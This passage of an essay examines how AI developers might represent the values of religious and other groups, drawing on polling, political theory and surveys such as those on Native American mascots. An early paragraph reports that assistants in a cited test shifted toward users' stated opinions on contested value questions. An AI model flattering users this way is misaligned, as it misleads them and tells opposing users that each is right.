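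The abortion trial gives some idea of how accurate a delegate might be. GPT-4o used a participant's written answers and their ratings of four statements, with reasons, to predict their rating of a fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When a participant had rated two statements differently, it put them in the right order 87.4% of the time.

Whether that is good enough depends on whether the mistakes favor one side. Suppose that 55 of 100 members prefer policy A and 45 prefer policy B. If every delegate has a 12.6% chance of voting the wrong way, A should still get about 54 votes. If only the delegates of A's supporters have that error rate and the rest make no mistakes, A should get about 48 votes and lose. Mistakes could well be one-sided when every delegate runs on the same language model. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, models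 acting as trustees for very different voters drifted towards the same defaults.

Personal alignment has another problem, even when the model knows its user perfectly. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* warns that an assistant can reflect each user's beliefs back at them. In a small test on contested questions of value, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both moved towards the user's opinion, rarely with good reason. Assistants that behave like this will tell both a dissenter and the elder who wants her expelled that they are right. The paper recommends that an assistant point out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and change its position only in response to reasons. A personal model could do this by answering a Catholic according to her own conscience while telling her what the Church teaches and how other Catholics see the question.

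A model for each member also doesn't help outsiders. If a Hindu asks what Sikhs believe about marriage, no particular Sikh's model is the right one to use. The developer still needs some account of the group, and a list of several statements probably suits that question better.

### Objections

*People supply too little data.* Participants in the abortion trial took a median of 26 minutes to give their opinions on one subject, and some wrote more than 1,000 words. Few users will do that separately for abortion, divorce and the Sabbath.

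The usual statistical remedy is to start from the group's average and adjust the estimate towards the individual as she answers questions. Suppose that a congregation's average support for women preachers is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, that one member's answers average 0.9, and that the developer gives the group's average the weight of four answers. After four answers of her own, the model estimates her support at (4 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.9) / 8 = 0.6. The estimate takes 36 answers to reach 0.84. The method works, but a dissenter has to answer many questions before the estimate is close to her view, while a typical member's estimate is accurate from the start.

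*Shared goods disappear when only individuals are consulted.* Taylor's argument about languages is a strong objection to personal alignment, because assistants that write in whatever language is most convenient for each user could speed up the loss of French in the Montreal office.

Asking people separately doesn't prevent them from telling the developer about shared goods, though. The public constitution includes a principle favoring responses that help "communities flourish together". The more demanding statement that put the common good ahead of individual preferences was also raised, but Polis dropped it because the clusters disagreed about it. Delegates could also vote for a joint plan to keep French in the office, which separate assistants can't do.

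*The participants are not typical members.* The organisers of the public constitution recruited through a survey company instead of an open call, which avoids the worst of this problem. But they admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted off-topic statements. They also could not balance the sample by race, since the survey company did not track it. In a strict religious community, the members with the most to fear from exposure may be the least willing to type their opinions into a website.

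Invited leaders are even less typical than the people who choose to take part, so uneven participation is a poor reason to go back to them. Polis also partly protects underrepresented minorities because its formula ignores the size of clusters. A minority that makes up 10% of participants when it should be 30% has the same power to block a statement, as long as enough of its members take part for Polis to find the cluster. The formula can't help people who don't take part at all.

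By Salkin's test, if an audience takes a statement from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, as the voice of a group, the machine becomes a new informal representative of that group, and no member can take it aside and argue with it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, responds to the machine by urging that AI support the human relationships in democratic life.

The people who run the procedure also have some of a spokesperson's power. Anthropic acknowledges this in *Collective Constitutional AI*, its 2023 post about the public constitution. The Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements by itself, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed, among others, a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records. The organisers then merged similar statements, though they admitted that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority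 opinion better.

Mushkani describes a subtler case in which community members compared computer-generated images of public spaces for qualities such as comfort and safety. Many answered that neither image was better. The training method required a winner in each pair, so it had no good way to use these answers, which might have meant "it depends who is sitting there". Mushkani concludes that a system can produce varied outputs while the people affected have no say over its categories or how it combines their answers.

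The best reply is that members can check an AI mediator's work more easily than a leader's. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on each other's statements as well as the AI's list, and adopting the list only if no participant's statement reveals a bloc that was wrongly left out. A bishop doesn't usually submit his account of what Catholics think to such a test. But the test uses the same threshold as the procedure, which is 20 people when 100 people are represented by five statements. A bloc of 10 could therefore show that the list left it out and still have no right to change it.

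## What counts as misrepresenting the members

Whether a list of statements that omits a bloc of ten people misrepresents them depends on what the developer claims the list shows. It may be accurate as a summary of what most members think, but it is false as an account of everything the members think. The four views first disagree on this point, because people who complain that a leader, a survey or a model got a group wrong often apply different tests.

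### Opinions, interests and decisions

One test for misrepresentation compares the spokesperson's statement with the members' opinions, meaning what they would say if they could answer freely. Another compares it with their interests, meaning what is good for them whether or not they want it. A third compares it with the decisions the group has made through its own procedures, such as a doctrine, a vote or a court's ruling.

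People who would defer to leaders are usually thinking of the group's decisions, since a tribal council can say with authority what it resolved. People who prefer statistics are thinking of members' opinions. Critics of leaders tend to appeal to both opinions and interests. Okin, for example, objected to French policy on polygamy because the wives disliked polygamy and because she thought it harmed them. Those who want to keep members distinct also care about opinions, but they object to any single statement that hides how the opinions vary.

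Interests are the hardest of these to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pitkin separated what people want from what is good for them whether or not they want it. The philosopher Brian Barry tried to avoid that gap by counting a policy as in someone's interest if it gives them more opportunity to get what they want. No definition has won general agreement, and political scientists have often studied the preferences people express instead.

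Interests still matter, because members can be wrong about their own situation. Suppose some farm workers like a pesticide because it saves them hours of weeding, and don't know that it is damaging their lungs. A spokesperson who asks the government to ban it serves their interests. If she adds that the workers want a ban, she misreports their opinions, however good her reasons. Anyone who sees themselves as a trustee can easily slip from saying what would be good for the members to saying what the members want.

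### Catholics and contraception

The statement "Catholics believe that contraception is wrong" is fairly accurate about the Church's teaching but badly wrong about most American Catholics. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics Say They Want the Church To Be 'More Inclusive'* (2025) reports a February 2025 survey of 1,787 American Catholics in which 84% said the Church should allow birth control and 15% said it should not. Pew had found almost the same split a year earlier. Even among Catholics who go to Mass every week, 72% wanted the Church to allow it. In six Latin American countries Pew surveyed, most Catholics also wanted the Church to allow birth control, including 86% in Argentina, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.

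The survey question was less specific than the doctrine. The Church already lets married couples space their children by abstaining on fertile days, but objects to methods such as condoms, pills and sterilisation. A Catholic who approved only of abstaining could have answered yes. But true support for those other methods would fall to half only if about 40% of those who answered yes approved only of abstaining. The question also asked what the Church should allow, which is not quite the same as asking whether contraception is wrong.

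So the statement about Catholics matches the group's decisions but not its members' opinions. The test of interests doesn't settle whether it misrepresents them, because the bishops think their teaching is good for Catholics and many of the 84% presumably disagree. Using either side's judgement to define Catholics' interests would assume that side is right.

A developer can avoid the error by writing two sentences, one about what the Church teaches and one about what most American Catholics want it to allow. Both are true, and neither requires deciding which is the real Catholic view. The developer still has to decide who counts as a Catholic. In the same survey, 59% of all Catholics wanted the Church to ordain women as priests, but only 41% of weekly Mass-goers did. A spokesperson who counts only weekly Mass-goers will report the opposite majority from a pollster who counts all Catholics,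 though neither has misreported anyone's opinion.

### Salkin's list of failures

Salkin has collected complaints about informal representatives, especially those who speak for oppressed groups. The table below lists eight of them, and its last column applies the tests of opinions, interests and decisions to each.

| Failure | What the representative does | Is it misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|
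| Unauthorised | Speaks without the group's permission | No |
| Unaccountable | Answers to nobody who can reliably punish or remove her | No |
| Inaccurate | Gets members' interests or circumstances wrong | Yes |
| Elitist | Assumes that less privileged members share her concerns | Yes |
| Homogenising | Leads the audience to think that members all agree | Yes |
| Concessive | Asks for too little, so that members struggle to ask for more later | Sometimes |
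| Overcommitting | Makes promises in the group's name without authority | Yes, of the group's decisions |
| Occlusive | Draws attention to herself and away from the group | Not by itself |

Malcolm X complained in 1963 that most of the Black people Americans heard speaking about race had been "put in that position by the white man himself". That is a serious complaint about how they were chosen, but any of them could still have described Black opinion correctly. A pollster has no permission to speak for anyone, yet may report a group's opinion to within a few percentage points. A group can also elect a spokesperson by a landslide and then find that she has misunderstood its members.

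Salkin counts only inaccuracy, elitism and homogenising as ways of mischaracterising people. Inaccuracy is the plainest. In 1827 the editors of *Freedom's Journal*, the first Black newspaper in the United States, objected that men they admired had described Black Americans "without becoming personally acquainted with the true state of things". Homogenising is harder to catch, because everything a spokesperson says may be true of some members. She repeats an opinion that many members hold, leaves out the other members' opinions, and lets the audience generalise. The result is flattening, a portrayal of the members as more alike than they are.

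Overcommitting a group, by making commitments it has not authorised, also counts as misrepresentation if that includes misreporting the group's decisions. At a closed-door meeting during the Montgomery bus boycott, Martin Luther King presented a list of requests and gave the city and the bus company reason to believe that the boycotters would keep to any agreement. Salkin argues that representatives have the power to make concessions for a group only if it has authorised them to do so. If the boycotters had not authorised King, he attributed to them a decision they had not made, even if most would have been happy with it.

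Concessions are a mixed case. A spokesperson who says "this is what I would accept" has said nothing false about anyone else, but the audience may hear it as the limit of what the members want, and that false belief can last for years. Du Bois's complaint about Washington's speech in Atlanta was partly that white listeners were only too glad to settle for what Washington asked.

Spokespeople who draw attention to themselves usually do a different kind of harm from misrepresentation. Bono, the Irish singer, has campaigned on HIV and poverty in Africa, and the journalist George Monbiot objected that world leaders who treat him as the representative of the poor don't invite the poor to speak. Bono could describe African poverty accurately and still take a place that an African campaigner would have filled. Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, calls this displacement. She also uses "occlusion"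 for what representatives do when they direct attention to some members at the expense of others. This becomes misrepresentation once the audience takes the favoured members' concerns for everybody's.

These differences matter to a developer because the failures need different remedies. A larger survey can correct an inaccurate account of a people's values, but it doesn't amount to their permission to use that account.

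### Where the errors come from

It is hard to see how a spokesperson could badly misrepresent the members if they chose her, she lives as they do, she gains nothing by misreporting them, and she reports only their unanimous answer to one question they have discussed. Misrepresentation becomes easier as each of these conditions fails.

When the audience picks the spokesperson, it can pick someone who suits the audience. Mansbridge has described a way for voters to choose representatives who already want what the voters want, and so don't need close watching. When an AI company invites a scholar to speak for a group, the company gets that advantage instead of the group's members. It will probably find someone who is comfortable talking to AI companies, and members who think the whole industry is wicked will have no spokesperson who shares their view. The scholar may still describe that view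 fairly, but those members had no chance to choose someone who was sure to do so.

A spokesperson can also differ from the members in circumstances, as Táíwò's argument about who gets into the room suggests, and in incentives. A community leader who has told a funder that his people are united has a reason to overlook a split. Even a leader who tries to represent the members honestly can be wrong if they hide their opinions from him too.

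A single spokesperson can't express the full range of members' views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Iris Marion Young's example of a Latino representative who, without meaning to, speaks for straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones. The difficulty grows with the number of questions. The Catholics Pew surveyed favoured allowing birth control (84%), in vitro fertilisation (83%), women deacons (68%), married priests (63%) and women priests (59%). A spokesperson might therefore describe the typical Catholic as wanting all five, but at most 59% can, because only 59% want women priests. If the five answers were unrelated, only about 18% would want all five. The answers are surely related, so the real figure is probably between 18% and 59%, but it can't be calculated from the published majorities.

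A spokesperson can also misrepresent people by claiming to speak for them without a mandate. In 2015 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, called himself an emissary of "the entire Jewish people" and described the planned nuclear deal with Iran as a threat to all of them. Jews in other countries had not elected him. The essayist David Harris Gershon replied that 52% of American Jews supported President Obama's diplomacy with Iran. Even if Netanyahu was right that the deal was bad for American Jews, he could still have been wrong to suggest that they shared his view.

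### When every majority is right

The remaining source of error can arise without bias, distance or ambition. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a paradox, now named after her, in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976). Suppose a congregation of 100 people, in five blocs of 20, answers three questions.

| Members | May women preach? | May divorced members remarry in church? | Should services be in English? | Majority answers they reject |
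|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | No | No | 2 of 3 |
| 20 | No | Yes | No | 2 of 3 |
| 20 | No | No | Yes | 2 of 3 |
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| *Majority answer* | *Yes (60)* | *Yes (60)* | *Yes (60)* | |

A spokesperson who reports every majority correctly will answer yes to all three questions. Yet 60 of the 100 members reject two of those answers, so they would prefer three noes to three yeses. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, use the same pattern with five voters and point out that the opposite answers would beat the majority's answers in a vote.

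The spokesperson reports the majority answer to each of the three questions correctly. If she misrepresents the members, it is by presenting the three answers together as a programme that most of them support. A model that learned the majority answer to each question separately, and always gave it, would have the same fault.

She could offer a more popular package by saying yes, yes and no. The first two blocs and the last two, 80 people in all, accept two of these three answers. But 60 members want services in English, so she would be wrong about the majority on that question, and the 20 people in the third bloc would reject all three answers. *The Price of Majority Support* (Fritsch and Wattenhofer, 2022) shows that there is always some package that at least half the members accept on at least half the questions, but that in the worst case it follows the majority on barely more than half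 of them. Even the test of opinions is therefore two tests, one for each answer and one for the package as a whole, and sometimes no package can pass both.

Fortunately, a spokesperson can often rule the paradox out with simple arithmetic. If more than half the members reject more than half of the majority answers, then each of those members accepts less than half. Even if everyone else accepts all of them, the average majority must be below

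½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

So the paradox can't occur when the majorities average at least 75%, a result known as Wagner's rule of three-fourths. The limit is lower when there are few questions. Someone who rejects most of five answers accepts at most two, or 40%, so the limit falls to ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 1 = 70%. The five majorities in the Catholic survey average 71.4%. Sampling error aside, at least half of American Catholics must therefore agree with most of the typical Catholic's five opinions, although far fewer may hold all five.

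Groups whose members think alike are also safe from the paradox. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) cites a proof that it can occur only if some pairs of members differ on about 41% of the questions or more. In the congregation, the first two blocs differ on two questions out of three.

The example counts every question equally, but people usually care about some more than others. If each of the first three blocs cares more about the question on which it says yes than about the other two together, all 100 members can be content with yes, yes and yes. Baharav and colleagues let each voter have their own priorities and find that this can also make matters worse, so that every package with majority support is very far from the majority answers. Differing priorities therefore don't remove the paradox, but they do favour someone who knows the members well. A priest may know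 what his parishioners would fight over, which a survey that records only yes and no can't show.

### Saying what no member believes

Groups can even say things that none of their members thinks. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's *Group Assertion* (2017) distinguishes two ways in which a group makes a statement. Its members can make the statement together, like stranded tourists who spell out "We Need Help" in the sand. Far more often, a spokesperson with the authority to speak for the group makes it for them. The spokesperson need not be a member. When a university department hires a lawyer to state its position in a lawsuit, the department asserts something through the lawyer that none of its members has asserted.

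In *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of Lackey's 2021 book of the same name, Dunn explains that people can authorise somebody else to speak for them but not to believe for them. A statement can therefore belong to a group even if no member believes it, because the speaker's authority doesn't depend on the members' beliefs. Lackey's best-known example is the tobacco company Philip Morris, which can lie about the safety of cigarettes only if it says they are safe while believing that they aren't.

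A spokesperson can misrepresent the members even if no one is dishonest. Dunn describes three workers deciding whether to give up some pay for new safety measures. They should do it only if the danger is serious, the measures would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Suppose each worker doubts a different one of these points and accepts the other two. Every point then passes by two votes to one, so a group that votes point by point will accept the pay cut, although all three workers think it is a bad idea. If the group has agreed to decide this way, a spokesperson who announces the cut reports its decision correctly, but anyone who takes her to be describing the workers' opinions will be wrong about all three.

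In *On Testimony*, an interview with 3:AM, Lackey describes a similar case in which members each enter figures into a system that combines them for a spokesperson to report. None of the members could vouch for the result. A company that pools thousands of believers' answers and publishes the result is much like that spokesperson, except that the believers may never have authorised it to speak for them.

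On Lackey's account, a spokesperson's authority depends little on whether other people accept it. Suppose a police chief with the sole power to appoint a spokesperson chooses a woman, Jane, in a town so sexist that the public ignores her and her fellow officers reject her. Lackey thinks Jane still speaks for the department. Salkin's informal representatives are almost the reverse, because an audience can make someone a representative even if nobody has authorized them. The two accounts are compatible, since Lackey asks whose statement it is and Salkin asks who has the power to shape what an audience believes. A developer can easily confuse this power with authority and assume that whoever it listens to can speak for the group.

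Lackey accepts that spokespersons can gain authority by inheritance, by a lack of objections, and even by seizure or coercion. In one of her examples, a protester named Mary starts by giving reporters her own opinion and becomes the group's spokesperson after several days in which no other protester objects. That seems reasonable for a small protest where objecting is easy, but less so where members fear the consequences. A dictator may have authority in Lackey's sense even though almost everyone he speaks for hates him. A statement can therefore pass the test of a group's decisions even when an outsider can learn almost nothing about the members from it.

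Her account divides group statements into coordinated and authorised ones, and Garibay Garcia argues in *Authority and group assertion* that this division leaves some cases out. But the point here depends only on cases where a spokesperson clearly has authority.

What a group believes is a separate question from what it says. According to Dunn, Lackey thinks that a group believes something only if a significant share of its "operative members" do and their reasons don't seriously conflict. If the operative members of the Catholic Church are its bishops, the Church may well believe that contraception is wrong although most American Catholics want it allowed. The condition about reasons rules out group belief when, for example, everyone in a department considers one candidate the best person to hire, but half admire her research and the other half hope she will ruin the place. A survey would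 show that the department agrees, but a model trained on that result would have no basis for predicting what the department would say about the next candidate.

### Groups that their spokespersons help create

So far, we have assumed that the members and their opinions exist before anyone speaks for them. Constructivists doubt that this is always true. The political theorist Michael Saward, constructivism's leading proponent, thinks representation begins with a claim. In his scheme, a maker puts forward a subject that stands for an object, the object relates to a referent, and the maker offers all this to an audience.

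For example, an organiser tells a meeting of delivery riders that her union speaks for underpaid workers who share an employer. She is the maker, the union is the subject, and her picture of underpaid workers with a common cause is the object. The riders are both the referent and the audience. Many of them may have arrived thinking of themselves as self-employed, with no opinion about collective bargaining. If they accept her claim, they begin to see themselves, and to want things, as a group.

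Another political theorist, Lisa Disch, makes a similar argument about mass politics. People form many of their political preferences in response to the parties and movements that want to represent them, so a representative can't simply follow preferences she is helping to form. Disch would judge representation by how open the whole system is to challenge from the people it represents.

Spokespersons can misrepresent a group's members even if spokespersons make groups. Saward's own scheme separates the referent, the actual people, from the object, the spokesperson's picture of them. If most of the riders work a few hours a week for pocket money and have different employers, the organiser's picture is wrong about them, whatever it later persuades them to think. The philosopher Thomas Fossen distinguishes acting for people, as a member of parliament does, from portraying them, as a picture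 does. A portrayal can change how people see themselves and still be inaccurate about them.

The constructivists do show that a claim about opinions needs a date. "The riders want to bargain collectively" may be false on Monday and true on Friday because the organiser persuaded them in between. Friday's agreement doesn't make Monday's statement true, and it is poor evidence that she understood the riders all along. Similarly, if young Sikhs learn from a chatbot what Sikhs believe, a later survey of Sikhs may match the chatbot's answers partly because the chatbot influenced some of the respondents.

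The challenge is weaker against the other tests. A group's past decisions are usually on record, so a new spokesperson can't change what they were. Saward's claim that people have no interests until someone represents them is hard to accept about wages. A rider whom a company underpaid last year was worse off before any organiser told him so, and Salkin treats gig workers as sharing economic interests whether or not they have noticed.

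Salkin also describes groups for which the constructivists are plainly right. People who "look Muslim" are a group only because others, such as officials enforcing a travel policy, treat them as one. They need not share a religion, and the only thing they agree on may be that the label is a mistake. Asking one of them what such people value already misrepresents them, and the most accurate reply is that there is no such group.

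## How far leaders and members disagree

Most of the good evidence on how often spokespersons misrepresent their members concerns elected politicians. Their accuracy is easy to check because a researcher can ask a legislator what share of her district supports a policy and compare her answer with a survey of the district. This tests whether she knows her constituents' opinions, but not whether she serves their interests or reports their decisions correctly.

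### Politicians' estimates of public opinion

For *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (2017), Broockman and Skovron surveyed about 1,800 American state legislators and candidates in October 2014. Each one estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with statements about subjects such as guns, abortion and same-sex marriage. A survey of 56,200 Americans had asked the same questions, so the researchers could work out what people in those districts thought.

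On average, the politicians overestimated how conservative their constituents were on all seven questions. They guessed that 48% supported background checks for all gun sales, when about 84% did. They underestimated support for banning assault rifles by 18 percentage points and for same-sex marriage by seven. Their guesses were most accurate on whether employers may refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds, with an error of less than four points. Democrats made these errors too, though Republicans accounted for much of the overall bias.

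The politicians were much better at telling districts apart. Their estimates were more liberal where constituents were more liberal. If every politician guesses 20 points too low, one whose district has 80% support guesses 60%, and one whose district has 60% support guesses 40%. Their guesses put the districts in the right order, but the second politician is wrong about what the majority wants. A bishop could also know that his diocese is more traditional than a neighboring one and still greatly overestimate how traditional it is.

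Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians mistake the people who contact them for the whole district. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of the US House to express an opinion, and they were especially likely to contact a member who was also a Republican.

In 2018 and 2019, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues surveyed 866 national and regional politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland for *Inaccurate Politicians*. All but the Swiss estimated general public opinion on eight policy proposals. They were wrong about which side the majority took 29% of the time, and 70% of those mistakes were on proposals where at least 60% of the public took the same side. Their estimates of support were off by an average of 17.6 percentage points.

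One comparison was with random guessing. If a share p of the public supports a proposal, someone who picks a number between 0 and 1 at random will be off by an average of

(p² + (1 − p)²) / 2,

which is 25 points when the public is evenly split and 41 points when 90% agree. On the proposals in this study, random guesses would have been off by about 29 to 32 points, so the politicians did know something. The other comparison was with ordinary citizens, whose guesses were off by 20.9 points. Politicians depend on voters for their jobs, yet they did only about three points better than people with nothing at stake. They were no better at estimating the opinions of their own party's voters.

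Politicians in these four countries also tended to overestimate how conservative people were, although in Canada and Germany they underestimated it on immigration. Conservatives there were generally no more likely than liberals to contact politicians, except about pensions. Greater contact from conservatives may therefore explain the American results, but it can't fully explain the results in these countries.

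Some leaders do better. The most accurate politician in the four countries was off by an average of only five points. Walgrave and colleagues also cite a 1996 study by Esaiasson and Holmberg that reached optimistic conclusions about Swedish members of parliament. But a 1965 study by Sigel and Friesema, one of the few to examine community leaders, reached pessimistic conclusions about the American leaders it covered.

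### Why priests and activists may differ

Priests and activists could misjudge their members more or less than politicians misjudge their constituents. Politicians have to guess the opinions of many thousands of strangers, though they have elections and pollsters to help them. An imam may have talked to most of the 200 people in his mosque, but he can't lose an election for misjudging them, and he hears little from members who have stopped coming. We can't tell from the surveys of politicians which of these differences matters more.

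The direction of the error may not carry over either. In an interview for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, a researcher who had studied influential people outside elected office said they showed a large "false consensus effect", believing that the public agreed with them. If religious leaders do the same, a liberal rabbi will think his congregation is more liberal than it is, and a conservative rabbi will make the opposite mistake.

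These studies also measure what leaders privately believe, which may differ from what they say in public. A community leader who correctly estimates that 40% of members disagree with him can still tell a reporter that everyone is united. To test a spokesperson, a researcher would need the leader's public statements, the leader's private estimate and the members' answers to the same question. Studies that collect all three for clergy or elders are hard to find.

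### Which members advocacy groups work for

A leader who knows what the members want may still work harder for some of them than for others. In *Do Interest Groups Represent the Disadvantaged?* (2006), the political scientist Dara Strolovitch looked for this in national organisations that represent marginalised Americans, such as women, racial minorities and the poor. Her book *Affirmative Advocacy* draws on a survey of 286 organisations and interviews with forty officials.

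She asked how active each organisation had been on particular issues and compared the issues by which members they affected. For a women's organisation, violence against women concerns members in general, affirmative action in universities mainly concerns relatively well-off members, and welfare reform mainly concerns poor ones. The organisations were substantially less active on issues affecting their disadvantaged subgroups than on those affecting advantaged ones.

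An organisation with a small staff might reasonably concentrate on the issues that affect the most members. That would explain why it does more about violence against women than about welfare reform, but not why it also does more about university admissions than about welfare reform, since both affect only some members. The officials reported their own activity and may have exaggerated their work for the worst-off to look fair, so the real gap could be larger.

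Strolovitch's survey measures how well organisations serve members' interests, not whether they describe members' opinions accurately. A women's organisation could accurately describe what poor women want from the welfare system and still spend the year working on other issues. In a later summary of her research, Strolovitch (2012) says that the bias is neither intentional nor universal. Many leaders know they should do better, and some organisations have found ways to speak effectively for their most marginal members. Her finding is a reason for developers to ask which members an organisation's work has helped, but not to assume that its leaders don't care about the others.

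### The dispute over Native American mascots

The best-documented disagreement between leaders and surveyed members concerns sports teams that use Native American names and images. For decades the main target of criticism was Washington's American football team, which called itself the Redskins until 2020.

The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI), founded in 1944, is the largest national organisation of tribal governments. Because its members are governments, its resolutions are fairly formal group decisions. The NCAI says its member nations have passed resolutions opposing Native-themed mascots by consensus since 1950.

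The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI) objects to "unsanctioned" mascots. Haskell Indian Nations University, which educates Native students, displays a "Fightin' Indians" logo across the centre of its basketball court (Scola et al., 2021). The Seminole Tribe of Florida has long allowed Florida State University to use its name. NCAI's position is therefore partly about who has the authority to permit such images, which an opinion poll can't settle. In July 2025 President Trump said that Native Americans wanted the old names back, and threatened to block the Washington team's new stadium unless it became the Redskins again. In *NCAI Condemns President Trump’s Call to Reinstate Harmful Mascot Imagery* (2025), NCAI calls "purporting to speak for our communities" an affront to tribal sovereignty.

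The results of the Washington Post's 2016 poll differed greatly from NCAI's account of Native opinion. Over five months of telephone surveys, interviewers asked more than 25,000 adults their race and put the Post's questions to the 504 who said they were Native American. Nine in ten said the team's name did not offend them. According to History News Network's *New poll finds 9 in 10 Native Americans aren’t offended by Redskins*, answers varied little by age, income, education, party or distance from a reservation.

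Fryberg, Eason and colleagues then surveyed 1,021 Native Americans for *Unpacking the Mascot Debate* (2020) and got a very different answer. Washingtonian reported that roughly half found the name offensive. Other surveys had also disagreed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Redskins offensive* mentions one from California State University, San Bernardino, and DCist, a local news site, lists a 2004 poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center and a 2019 poll by the firm Wolvereye.

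| Survey | Native Americans who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, 2004 | A small part of a very large national survey | 9% found the name offensive |
| San Bernardino | 98, in a survey of 400 people | 67% called it "a racial or racist word and symbol" |
| Washington Post, 2016 | 504, by telephone | 90% not offended |
| Wolvereye, 2019 | 500, online | 68% not offended |
| Fryberg and colleagues, 2020 | 1,021 | About half found it offensive |

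Critics of the Post's poll objected that it took people's word that they were Native American. In The Nation's *On the Shameful and Skewed 'Redskins' Poll*, a writer with 50 first cousins enrolled in the Navajo and Yankton Dakota nations said that none of them liked the name. The cousins are not a random sample either, but the objection to relying on self-identification is serious because some Americans wrongly believe they have Native ancestry.

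Only 44% of the Post's respondents said they were enrolled in a tribe. But even if the 10% of respondents who took offence were all enrolled, they would make up only about 23% of enrolled respondents, well short of a majority. Mistaken ancestry can't easily explain the result either. For half of the genuinely Native respondents to have found the name offensive, at least 80% of the sample would have had to be wrong about being Native.

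The Post's best defence is that it drew a random national sample, as it told the television station WUSA9. Fryberg and colleagues recruited people online, which made it easier to reach many Native Americans but harder to know whom they had missed.

The two surveys worded their questions differently. The Post took its main question from the Annenberg poll, as a Post reporter explained in KSJD's *Poll Finds Most Native Americans Aren't Offended By Redskins Name* (2016). It asked people whether, as Native Americans, they found the name offensive or weren't bothered by it. Someone who disliked the name slightly had to choose one or the other. Fryberg and colleagues gave people statements such as "I find it offensive" and a seven-point scale from disagreement to agreement, which left room for mild dislike. But survey respondents tend to agree with statements they are shown, so this wording may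 have raised the study's figure.

Answers in the Post's own poll varied with the wording of the question. Mediaite's *Poll* reports that 73% said the word "Redskin" was not offensive to Native Americans at all. Since 90% were not offended by the team's name, at least 17% were not offended by the name but did not say the word was completely inoffensive. The San Bernardino question measured offence even less directly, because a person can call "Redskins" a racial word without taking offence at it.

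The University of Michigan's *Native American mascots, names, chants* reported that 67% of people who often took part in tribal or cultural practices found the name offensive. The Native news outlet ICT reported that young people and citizens of federally recognised tribes were also more likely to object. A survey's result therefore depends partly on how many of these people it reaches.

This can't explain the whole difference between the polls, though. Suppose half the participants in the later study often took part in these practices. For the total to reach 50%, about 33% of the other half must have found the name offensive. A survey of only that other half would still have found more than three times the Post's 10%. The rest of the difference must come from how the researchers found and questioned people, a change in opinion between the surveys, or a serious error in one of them.

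In its report on the later study, Washingtonian wrote that 65% of participants were offended by fans doing the "tomahawk chop" and 73% by fans imitating Native dances. The University of Michigan gives the same two figures for participants who often took part in cultural practices. The magazine seems to have presented the most engaged members' opinions as everyone's, and critics accuse leaders of doing the same.

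Both sides claimed more than the surveys support. The National Congress of American Indians (NCAI) says it shares the "unified voice" of hundreds of tribal nations. That may be true of their governments, but about half the people in the study most favourable to NCAI did not say they found the name offensive. After the Post's poll, Dan Snyder, who then owned the team, said Native Americans agreed that the name stood for honour, respect and pride, but people can say a name doesn't offend them without believing that it honours them.

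The campaign's leaders, including NCAI's executive director, did not dispute the Post's figures. In a statement quoted in *Washington Post conducts poll on Native views of racist mascot* (2016), they said the results showed that Native Americans were resilient, but that resilience did not entitle the league to profit from a slur. This moves the argument from members' opinions to their interests. *The Psychosocial Effects of Native American Mascots* (2022) also criticizes the debate for focusing mostly on attitudes, and reviews research on how mascots affect people. In one set of experiments, Native students who had just seen such images reported lower self-esteem and thought less of their communities. The experiments measured short-term effects, but if the results are right, a mascot can harm people who don't mind it.

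A developer could truthfully tell users that tribal governments have opposed these mascots for decades, that surveys of Native Americans have produced very different results about the Washington name, and that the most culturally engaged people object most. Saying simply that Native Americans find the name offensive, or that they don't mind it, would leave out the views of many people.

### When members misjudge one another

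An experiment in Saudi Arabia suggests that ordinary members can misjudge their group too, so a developer who asks one of them instead of a leader may still get a wrong answer. *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, describes the experiment, which brought together 500 young married men in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same part of the city. Each man said privately whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many others in the room had said yes.

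About 87% said yes, but roughly three quarters of the men underestimated how many others did. The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure for their session. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who were told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. A few months later, about 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% in the other group. The difference in how many had such a job was too small to be reliable.

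The men may have answered insincerely, but that wouldn't easily explain why learning the figure changed what they did for their wives. The study tests how well members know other members' opinions. It suggests that when people hide what they want, known as preference falsification, they can mislead fellow members as well as outsiders. If a company had asked one of these men what Saudi men think about women working, he would probably have overstated the opposition.

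An older study shows how one person's views can pass for a community's. In the late 1920s the psychologist Richard Schanck lived in a small Methodist community in New York State he called Elm Hollow. Its members told him that playing cards and drinking were wrong, but many later did both with him behind closed doors. Much of the public strictness came from Mrs Salt, an elderly minister's daughter, whose opinions her neighbours took for everyone else's. A visitor asking what Elm Hollow's Methodists believed would have heard the strict view from her, and also from the card players if their neighbours were present.

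## What happens to dissenters when a model is aligned to a group

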